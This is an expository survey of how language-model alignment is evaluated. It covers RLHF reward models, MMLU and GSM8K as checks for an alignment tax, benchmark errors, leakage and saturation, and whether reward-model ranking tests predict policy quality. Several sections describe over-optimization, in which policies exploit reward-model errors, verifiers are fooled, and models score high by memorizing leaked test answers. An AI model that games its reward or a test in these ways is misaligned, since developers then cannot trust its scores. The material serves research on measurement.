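# Measuring personalized alignment: why it has no counterpart to MMLU and GSM8K

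## General and personalized alignment, and the missing test

Aligning a language model means adjusting it after its initial training so that it behaves the way people want. For most chatbots, the developer pools judgments from many people and trains a single model on them. Personalized alignment aims for responses that suit a particular user, who may want two sentences where someone else wants two pages. Developers of general models can check their work on public tests with fixed answers. Two of the best known are MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) claimed in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that personalized alignment has no such test.

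### One policy for everyone

The standard method for general alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the procedure that most later work starts from. They began with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a piece of text but often failed to do what a user asked, and hired 40 contractors to supply the feedback.

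The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, the first model, called the policy, wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy toward responses that scored higher.

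*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the usual formula for linking rankings to scores. If the reward model assigns scores r₁ and r₂ to two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the responses that people chose.

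Most implementations also subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. They measure this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new policies give every response the same probability and grows as those probabilities diverge. Without the penalty, training to maximize the reward can produce a policy that writes nonsense.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure aligns the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked the results about as much as those who had, so the model had not merely picked up the quirks of 40 individuals. But the procedure still produced a single policy, and the paper left open how that policy would do on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

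### Adding the user

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of such disagreement, in which two people ask a model for its view on gene editing. One wants efficacy figures and a discussion of off-target effects. The other wants an everyday comparison and a brief note on safety. In the survey's description of pooled training, the probability that the general policy gives a response should equal the average, over all users, of the probability that each user's own ideal policy would give it. In symbols, π_s(y|c) = E_u[π_p(y|u,c)], where y is the response, c the context and u the user.

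An average of users' preferences may suit none of them. Suppose half of all users prefer the technical answer about gene editing and half prefer the plain one. A general dataset records a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, so half its rows on this prompt contradict the other half, and a reward model can do no better than score the two answers equally. Equal scores summarize the population correctly but are useless for choosing an answer for either kind of user.

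Personalized alignment adds the user to each record, alongside the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. This removes the contradiction, because the conflicting records belong to different people. In Rezk and colleagues' design, the reward model has a shared part, trained on many users, and a small set of numbers for each individual. For a new user, researchers keep the shared part fixed and fit only the individual numbers to that user's comparisons.

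A personal reward model still has to influence the responses the user gets. Rezk and colleagues argue that running reinforcement learning separately for each user would cost far too much at scale, so they concentrate on reward-guided decoding, in which all users share one policy. At each step, the policy proposes a few candidate next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the program adds a weighted personal reward to each candidate's log-probability and picks the one with the highest total. Best-of-N is a cruder method that generates N complete responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In-context learning uses no reward model and instead puts examples of the user's past choices into the prompt. In all three methods, the "personalized policy" is a shared model plus either a personal reward model or examples of the user's choices.

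Researchers have mostly graded such systems by reward-model accuracy. They hold out some of a user's comparisons and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. This takes few resources and tests whether the reward model has learned something about the user. But it only grades how the model scores two existing responses, not the new response that the policy will write for the user.

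### Two tests with an answer key

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU. It holds 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, which students gathered from free online sources such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns 25%. An invented item in the same style:

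> An ideal gas in a sealed, rigid container is heated from 300 K to 600 K. Its pressure (A) halves, (B) stays the same, (C) doubles, (D) quadruples.

The recorded answer is C. In the original procedure, the prompt ends with the word "Answer:", and the program takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of the four, as the model's answer. According to Lambert, evaluators now more commonly let models trained with RLHF write out their reasoning, then search the text for a letter. Either way, a program compares the model's letter with the recorded one, and the score is the percentage of questions on which they match. A model that solves the physics problem correctly but words its answer in a form the program doesn't recognize gets no credit.

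GSM8K comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Human writers composed about 8,500 problems, of which roughly 1,000 form the test. Each takes between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic and ends in a number. Again an invented item:

> A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each. She sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning and gives away 5 in the afternoon. How many rolls are left?

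The baker starts with 48 rolls, sells 36 and gives away 5, which leaves 7. The model writes out its solution in ordinary language, but only the final number is graded. A solution can therefore pass because two errors cancel out, and an otherwise clear solution fails if it gets the last subtraction wrong. Cobbe and colleagues knew that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number and accepted this so that grading could be automatic.

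Both tests are downstream benchmarks, which here means fixed tests of the finished policy's own output that anyone can score without the reward model from training. Both also depend on an answer key that is the same for every user. For example, if the correct answer is that the pressure of the gas doubles, that answer is correct for both an expert and a beginner, even if they would like it explained differently.

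Other researchers had suggested that the future of evaluation lay in free text. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice for MMLU because it is easy to score, whereas free text, they argued, is "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and has no standard metric. That choice is sensible for a test of knowledge. It suits personalization much less well, because much of what users disagree about (length, tone, how technical to be) shows up only in free text.

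### When the reward rises and the responses get worse

Independent scoring matters because a reward model only estimates what people would choose. Training against it pushes the policy toward high scores, including those that are high by mistake. Most of the early gain is real, but once the policy has used up the easy improvements, more and more of the extra score comes from the reward model's errors. Researchers call this over-optimization. Unlike a model that overfits by memorizing its training examples, an over-optimized policy does get better at what it is scored on, but the score no longer matches what people would choose.

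Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. With more optimization, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell, even where the proxy score was still climbing. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the formula R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the proxy score is much higher than at the start.

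The amount of preference data limits how much a policy can gain from optimizing a reward model. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since shown that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training allows. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about the rest, so in their model the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2M. The expected best of many random draws from a bell curve rises only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. In practice, K should grow in step with log M, since a smaller K leaves some of the available improvement unused and a larger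 one risks over-optimization. Experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons fitted the law closely.

A single user supplies far fewer than 600 comparisons. In one of the datasets that Rezk and colleagues used, new users average about 15. Neither scaling study covers this case directly, because a personal reward model learns mostly from other users' data, so their formulas can't give a precise limit here. Still, the user-specific part of the reward is based on very little data, which makes the reward score weak evidence that personalization worked.

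GSM8K shows why an answer key is useful. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a kind of reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and used it for best-of-N. Accuracy improved as they raised the number of solutions per problem to 400, then began to drop. They attributed the drop to wrong solutions that fool the verifier, which a wide enough search will find. The verifier's scores alone would not have revealed the drop, since the top score among 800 solutions is on average at least as high as the top score among 400. They could detect it because they had the correct answers to check against.

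### What the claim says

Rezk and colleagues make the claim in one sentence of the introduction to their December 2025 paper. They write that personalized alignment, unlike standard RLHF, "lacks downstream benchmarks" that measure policy performance, and they cite MMLU and GSM8K as examples of what is missing. Just before this, they criticize the field for assuming that better reward models will lead to better policies. They expect that assumption to fail under Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They offer no evidence that general RLHF relies on the two tests beyond citing the papers that introduced them. Later they call for more benchmarks built on text that users wrote, "analogous to GSM8K/MMLU for general RLHF", and they contribute one, Pref-LaMP.

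In context, that sentence contains three claims: that MMLU and GSM8K serve as standards for general RLHF, that personalization has no equivalent, and that this lack does harm. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and settling them would take different kinds of evidence.

Whether MMLU and GSM8K are standards for RLHF depends on how developers have used them and whether their scores respond to preference training at all. There are reasons to doubt that they are. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining, before any human feedback. Ouyang and colleagues judged their policies mainly by asking contractors to rate the output, and used public test sets as a second check. Lambert places MMLU and GSM8K in a middle period of RLHF evaluation, after the early chat tests and before today's harder tests of reasoning and tool use.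 *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts from the premise that benchmark performance does not fully reveal which models people prefer. If the purpose of RLHF is to produce responses that people like, an exam in college chemistry is an odd way to check. It does provide a score that doesn't come from the reward model, but that is a more limited role than serving as the standard.

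Whether personalization lacks an equivalent to MMLU and GSM8K depends on what counts as an equivalent. Candidates are easy to find. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) cites LaMP and LongLaMP as benchmarks for short and long personalized text. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, lists ALOE and PrefEval, which test whether a system can work out a user's preferences over a conversation and keep following them. If "equivalent" means any fixed test of what a personalized policy writes, the claim that none exists was already false when Rezk and colleagues made it, since they built Pref-LaMP from part of LaMP. But a few datasets do not refute the claim if "equivalent" means a test that most papers in the field report and that has a trustworthy answer key for each user.

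To test whether the missing benchmark harms the field, researchers can rank several personalization methods by reward-model accuracy, rank them again by the quality of what their policies write, and see whether the two orders agree. If they do, the missing benchmark does little harm, because reward-model accuracy, which is easier to measure, already picks the right method. Rezk and colleagues report that the orders hardly agree. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a strong correlation between scores on its own ranking test and the quality of the policy's output, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. The two results don't directly contradict each other, since the pairs in *Personalized RewardBench* are matched for general quality and differ only in how well they meet the particular user's needs. Ranking tests may mislead mainly when their pairs are badly chosen, in which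 case better pairs would fix some of the problem without a new benchmark.

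## What MMLU and GSM8K show about a model trained with RLHF

Preference training changes the same weights that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so it can make the model's answers more pleasant to read but its arithmetic worse. Researchers call such losses the alignment tax. The reward score can keep rising while the model loses abilities, so researchers test the model before and after preference training on benchmarks that aren't part of the training, such as MMLU and GSM8K.

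### Losses the reward score doesn't show

Ouyang and colleagues found an alignment tax when they trained InstructGPT in 2022: scores on some public language tests fell after the training. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used the same before-and-after design with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. Their baseline was the model after fine-tuning on chat data. For most of the preference training, they ran best-of-N in a loop. They sampled several responses to each prompt, fine-tuned the model on the best one, and repeated the process with the updated model.

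As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at French-to-English translation and reading comprehension. Its scores on common-sense questions improved for a while, then fell too. A team that tested only common sense, and only early on, would have concluded that preference training was improving the model overall. The study shows that preference training can make a model worse at other tasks, but it didn't test whether MMLU or GSM8K would detect this.

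Lin and colleagues then looked for ways to avoid the loss. Stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added parameters all reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave the best trade-off in nearly every comparison. If θ₀ is the baseline's weights and θ is the trained model's, the averaged weights are (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the fully trained model). To choose α sensibly, a developer needs to know how much ability the model has lost as well as how much reward it has gained, and only an outside test can measure the lost ability.

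### A recent paper that reports both tests

Lan's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), shows how a current method paper uses MMLU and GSM8K. Lan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips reinforcement learning and adjusts the model directly to make the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. To create the pairs, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and a public reward model, rather than a person, picked the best and the worst.

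The thesis also proposes a modification called MaPPO. Standard DPO treats one response in every pair as clearly better, even if the reward model scores the two 0.95 and 0.91 out of 1. It can then widen the gap between two good responses by making both less probable. MaPPO multiplies the rejected response's part of the training objective by the difference in reward, here 0.04, so training hardly pushes down the rejected response's probability when the two scores are close.

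Lan tested five versions of the model. The "iterative" versions went through three rounds of training, each with new responses from the current policy. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each response with a reference response, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. IFEval measures how well a model follows explicit instructions.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | IFEval | MMLU | GSM8K |
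|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 27.0 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 71.8 | 81.7 |
| DPO | 32.0 | 45.5 | 73.2 | 71.9 | 71.3 |
| DPO with MaPPO | 38.2 | 59.2 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 80.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 33.8 | 46.9 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.2 |
| Iterative DPO with MaPPO | 39.1 | 61.6 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 82.0 |

Plain DPO gained 5 points on AlpacaEval and lost more than 10 on GSM8K. GSM8K has roughly 1,000 test questions, so the sampling error on such a difference is about 2 points, and the choice of questions can't explain the loss. The table gives only one score for each version, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if Lan repeated the training. MMLU changed by 0.1 points, well within its sampling error of about half a point. Someone who ran only MMLU would have reported no alignment tax, even though the model had become much worse at grade-school math. MaPPO removed most of the GSM8K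 loss.

The top and bottom rows of the table show the opposite limitation. The two models are practically tied on GSM8K and about a point apart on MMLU. But the judge prefers the fully trained model's responses far more often, by 12 points on AlpacaEval and almost 19 on Arena-Hard. From MMLU and GSM8K alone, a developer could hardly tell that preference training had achieved anything. Plain DPO even scores below the untrained model on GSM8K, though it scores higher on both judged tests.

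MMLU and GSM8K measure whether a model has kept its knowledge and its ability to reason through a problem, not whether anyone likes its responses. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard come closer to measuring that, but they rely on a language model's judgments, and in this experiment another model also supplied the training preferences. Lan lists more extensive human evaluation as future work.

### Who stands in for the user

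Before language models became common as judges, developers of general models paid people to compare responses. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that was both trained and tested using human judgments. Besides the usual reward models for preference, DeepMind trained one to predict whether Sparrow had broken one of 23 rules, such as a rule against offering financial advice. In the evaluation, raters chose between Sparrow's response and those of two baseline systems. Participants also tried to provoke Sparrow into breaking a particular rule, and succeeded in 8% of conversations.

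The raters sometimes disagreed on whether Sparrow had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues attributed this partly to missing knowledge and unclear rules, and partly to the disagreement that comes with any human judgment. They still treated a higher average preference rate as a sign of a better model. That is reasonable for a single policy that serves everyone, because it can't give each rater a different response.

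The best-known measure of pooled preference is Arena, a public website where people enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, the leading models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings between 1,481 and 1,503 in March 2026. Under the usual chess formula, a model with a 22-point lead over another would win about 53% of the votes between them.

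Like pooled training data, pooled votes can hide disagreement. That 53% could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent between the two models, or that 53% of voters always prefer one and 47% always prefer the other. The difference is central to personalization, though it hardly matters to a company choosing one model for all its customers.

Voters may also reward length or style regardless of accuracy. Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can gain an advantage by testing several variants of a model on the site, and that training on Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena. A high rating may therefore partly reflect practice on the platform, which is one reason to keep a test with fixed answers alongside the votes.

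The judged tests in Lan's table use one model as the judge instead of a crowd. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 questions, and a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with its own. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and the same judge compares each response with one from an older GPT-4. The AlpacaEval score is corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer responses. The correction makes sense if this preference is a flaw in the judge, but some users want long responses, and for them it removes part of what the test should measure.

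IFEval needs no judge because a program can check whether a response follows its instructions, such as a minimum number of words. This works when the user states a preference in the prompt, but much of personalization concerns preferences that the user stated earlier or never stated.

### What makes the two tests useful as checks

MMLU and GSM8K can't replace any of these instruments, but they have a combination of properties that none of the others fully shares:

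- Each question has one recorded answer for every user.
- A program can do the scoring, which makes it cheap to test every version of a model.
- The score doesn't depend on the reward model from training.
- There are enough questions to detect fairly small changes. With two models at around 75%, the sampling error on the difference is about 2 points for 1,000 questions and half a point for the 14,000 or so in MMLU's test set.
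- Any laboratory can run the same questions and compare its results with published ones.

Comparisons of scores between laboratories are the least reliable. Stanford HAI reports that changing the prompt's wording moves MMLU scores by 4% to 5%, and that developers often use their own prompting methods. A two-point gap between two companies' scores therefore means little. The problem mostly disappears when one team uses the same prompts to test a model before and after training. Lin and colleagues tested models this way, as did Lan.

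A test of personal preferences cannot have a single answer for everyone. It could in principle have the other four properties, although each is harder to achieve when the answers differ from person to person.

### Wrong answers in the key

The answer keys are not fully reliable. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error, based on 14 experts' review of 100 questions in each of the 57 subjects. Some questions are unclear, some have no correct option or more than one, and some have the wrong answer on record. Virology was by far the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions checked. Without the faulty virology questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model moved from sixteenth place to first.

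GSM8K also contains faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) ran several leading models on 300 of its questions and inspected every question that at least one model missed. They removed 26 as badly written and corrected the recorded answer to one more. One of the removed problems describes ten stalls of cows and later mentions twenty. The paper gives the share of faulty questions as 5%, but these counts come to 9%. Leading models were already scoring about 95%, so there were more faulty questions than wrong answers. Models also made some mistakes on sound questions, but a score of 95% gave developers little reason to look for them.

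Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found a quicker way to locate bad questions. On a sound test, models that answer a given question correctly should tend to have higher total scores. If strong models miss a question and weak ones get it right, the recorded answer is probably wrong or the question ambiguous. Truong and colleagues tested this method on 997 GSM8K questions, 88 of which human reviewers had marked as invalid. Correcting the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, from third from last to second place.

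The AI Index cites the same paper for a much higher error rate on GSM8K, 42%. That figure covers only the 50 questions that looked most suspicious, of which 21 were invalid. In the whole sample, about 9% of questions were invalid.

Errors of this size can change the ranking of models with similar scores. They affect a before-and-after comparison less, because the same faulty questions appear in both tests and mostly lower both scores. A few bad questions can't explain a 10-point loss like the one in Lan's experiment, unless training changed how the model handles those particular questions.

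### Leaked questions

Both tests are public, so their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. Gema and colleagues found a hint of this in professional law and formal logic, where models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones. A model that works out its own answer should disagree with a wrong answer key, so one that gives the same wrong answer may have memorized it.

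*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* tested more directly whether leaked problems had inflated GSM8K scores. It introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems that match the originals in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorization. Many leading models showed hardly any drop, and every model could solve at least some problems it had never seen. Leaks had therefore inflated some scores, but they don't account for the general rise.

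Memorization could hide an alignment tax in a before-and-after study, because a model that has memorized an answer may still give it after RLHF has damaged its ability to work the answer out. New questions reduce this risk, but they also go out of date. Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard, which used GSM1k, has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025.

### Scores near the ceiling

The more common complaint in 2026 is that the tests have become too easy. Stanford HAI reports that the best models score at or above the human baseline on MMLU. Even on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with over 12,000 ten-option questions, the top 15 models scored within about 4 points of each other early in the year.

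*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines saturation in 60 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The paper defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models have come close to the highest score anyone achieves and the differences between them are too small to distinguish from noise. Its saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores divided by the estimated error on that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92.

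By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were at 0.7 or above, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those were above 0.9. These counts depend on a debatable choice to estimate the error as if a test with n questions had only √n, so 14,000 questions count as about 118. They did this to keep the largest tests from dominating. Using n instead moved more than 80% of the benchmarks into a different one of their five bands but hardly changed the order. The ranking of the benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

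Smaller tests were more saturated, and older tests tended to be as well. Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, though only four of the benchmarks did so. Asking for free text instead of a choice between fixed options made no visible difference either. Personalization benchmarks have to use free text, but that alone won't keep them useful for longer.

Developers of the leading models have stopped publishing MMLU scores. In August 2026, Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no public MMLU score for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max, though they note that a company may have run the test without publishing the result. The Indian model Sarvam-105B reported 90.6% on MMLU. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, it scored 11.2% with tools, against 64.7%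 for Claude Opus 5. An MMLU score above 90% therefore no longer shows that a model is close to the best.

Scores near the maximum are less of a problem for detecting an alignment tax than for ranking models. If a model scores 95% on 1,000 questions before preference training, the sampling error on a before-and-after difference is only about 1 point, so a fall to 90% would be obvious. But an easy test misses damage to harder skills. A model could become worse at graduate-level physics and still answer every grade-school math question correctly. Developers who want to detect such damage need harder questions, which tests such as MMLU-Pro supply in the same format.

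A perfect score still leaves much unmeasured, because the program checks only the final answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how much information the rest of the response contains. The researchers took questions that the three best models of the previous six months had all solved, and kept only newer models' correct solutions. A language model then compared these solutions in pairs. The researchers used its judgments to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions, and their error was about one fifth of what they got from the scores alone.

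The method failed when models changed too much, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of 2025. The study was also about ability rather than taste. But if correct solutions differ enough to show which model is stronger, they can also differ in ways users care about, and grading against an answer key ignores all of these differences.

### How far "standard for general RLHF" is accurate

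Rezk and colleagues are right to call MMLU and GSM8K standard if "standard" means a familiar way to check that preference training hasn't damaged a model. Lan's thesis uses them this way and reports a serious loss on GSM8K. MMLU is no longer standard for frontier models, at least in the results companies publish, but the harder tests that have replaced it work in much the same way.

Developers use pooled votes and language-model judges, not MMLU and GSM8K, to find out whether general RLHF has succeeded. These methods have no objective answer key, and neither does personalized alignment. In general alignment, developers handle this by averaging over people or using one judge to represent them.

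Anyone can run MMLU or GSM8K on a personalized policy, which would be a sensible way to check whether adapting to a user has made the model less capable. Arena is harder to replace, because a personalized policy needs a measure of whether its responses suit one particular user, and a pooled vote can't provide that.

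## Whether reward-model tests predict policy results in general RLHF

Developers usually choose a reward model before they train a policy, because training a separate policy for every candidate would cost too much. They compare the candidates on ranking tests, which measure how accurately each one ranks prepared sets of better and worse responses. This makes sense only if the reward models that rank responses best also produce the best policies, which researchers can check in general RLHF.

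Researchers score several reward models on a ranking test and use each one to train or steer a copy of the same policy. They then score the resulting policies on downstream benchmarks such as GSM8K and calculate the correlation between the reward-model scores and the policy scores. A Pearson correlation of 1 means that policy scores rise in a straight line with reward-model scores, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. A negative value means that reward models with higher test scores tended to produce worse policies.

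Each reward model adds only one policy to the comparison, and training a policy takes a lot of compute. So even if a ranking test contains thousands of pairs, the evidence that it predicts policy results may come from only a handful of policies.

### Early studies with few reward models

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a ranking test designed to catch reward models that favor style over content. In most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so the wrong one doesn't come from a weaker model. Each response has a short, a long and a formatted version. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong response. When the wrong response had the more attractive style, the reward model with the best overall score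 ranked 46.6% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the test predicts policy results, using four reward models and the four policies trained with them by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. They evaluated the policies on GSM8K, a set of reasoning puzzles, two coding tests and two safety tests. The correlation between the reward models' scores on the test and the policies' results was 0.55, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. For RewardBench, the first widely used ranking test, the correlation was 0.21.

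Those p-values are what 12 data points would give, which is consistent with four reward models each measured in three areas. But the three points from each reward model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The paper's abstract calls the correlation strong, but four reward models are too few to justify that description.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Part of it combines best-of-N with answer keys. Four language models each wrote 32 responses to each question from five tests, including MMLU-Pro and a set of competition math problems, and a program marked every response right or wrong. The researchers checked how often the response with the highest reward was correct as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. With a perfect reward model, adding candidates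 would never lower accuracy. On the coding test, many reward models became less accurate beyond a certain number of candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had on GSM8K.

Frick and colleagues also tested nine popular reward models in full training runs. They used each to label responses to 8,000 prompts, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the labels with DPO, and entered the resulting policies anonymously on Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The best policy was rated 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model. Four of the nine were rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

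Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and these ratings. With nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and they had compared many measures against the same nine results. Accuracy on earlier Arena votes was the most predictive measure, so the predictor and the outcome came from visitors to the same website. Measures based on answer keys predicted the ratings less well.

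Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had deliberately picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the test had only small differences to predict. But a developer choosing among the leading reward models faces the same situation.

### Best-of-N and PPO give different answers

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on a much larger scale. Their ranking test has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

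Malik and colleagues first tested 113 reward models with best-of-N. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had not yet had preference training, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven downstream tests, including GSM8K. Each reward model's downstream score was the score of the responses it ranked highest. The correlation between these downstream scores and RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87. They chose a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger ones got so many of the 16 right that the reward model's choice made little difference. The correlation may therefore not hold for stronger policies.

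Malik and colleagues then trained the same starting model with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. The PPO score is an average over nine tasks from the evaluation suite built for the Tulu 3 models. They dropped HumanEval from the suite because it overlaps with its newer version, and DROP because they had trouble extracting the answers. They don't list the remaining nine, so it is unclear how much of the average comes from tests with answer keys. The table groups the results from the paper's appendix. The best-of-N and PPO averages cover different tasks, so only scores within a column are comparable.

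| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's own lineage, strong | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Policy's own lineage, poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Policy's own lineage, trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

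The starting model scored 54.1, so PPO with any of the nine strong reward models in the first row gained at least 5 points. But their ranking scores hardly predicted the size of the gain. The reward model with the highest ranking score, 68.5, produced a policy that scored 59.8, while one with a ranking score of 55.5 produced the best policy, at 60.7. Across the nine, the correlation between ranking score and PPO score is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine models. For best-of-N, the correlation across the same nine is 0.71, but it falls to 0.35 without the weakest one.

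Adding the three poor reward models, which Malik and colleagues trained on reversed preferences as a control, raises the PPO correlation from −0.26 to 0.88. A ranking test can therefore predict policy quality well across a wide range of reward models and still be useless for choosing among the good ones. It also helps developers avoid the worst ones. The reward model that scored 6.1 left the policy 16 points below its starting score.

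One possible explanation is that all nine reward models were good enough and something else limited the policy. If so, the ranking test may be detecting real differences between reward models that don't affect the finished policy. A Tulu model trained by DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3, about the same as the PPO policies, which is consistent with this explanation.

The PPO scores also don't reflect some over-optimization. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from several training settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be reported at its highest score.

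### Why lineage matters

The third row of the table is harder to explain as a ceiling. Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest ranking score (72.6) also gave the best result in best-of-N sampling. But PPO with the same reward model produced a policy that scored 54.5, almost no improvement on the starting model, so a developer who chose the reward model by ranking score alone would have gained little from training.

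Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the sequence of models from which a reward model descends. Developers typically build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. The policy and the nine strong reward models came from Tulu models, whereas the three reward models in the third row came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both families descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training, but this difference was enough to remove most of the benefit of PPO.

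The preference data can't be the whole explanation, because one of the Llama-based reward models was trained on the same data as most of the nine and its policy still reached only 56.4. The lineage gap also remained when Malik and colleagues reran PPO with a weaker KL penalty. Matching the reward model's training prompts to PPO's matters too. The two reward models in the last row came from Tulu but were trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used, and their policies fell short by a smaller amount.

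They don't establish the mechanism, but they found that reward models tend to rank text from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do. They recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage instead of downloading the reward model itself.

Reward-model errors probably do less harm in best-of-N than in PPO because best-of-N never changes the policy. The reward model only picks among 16 responses, which is close to what the ranking test measures. PPO keeps changing the policy to produce responses that get a high reward, including kinds of response that no ranking test contained.

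### Some ranking errors help

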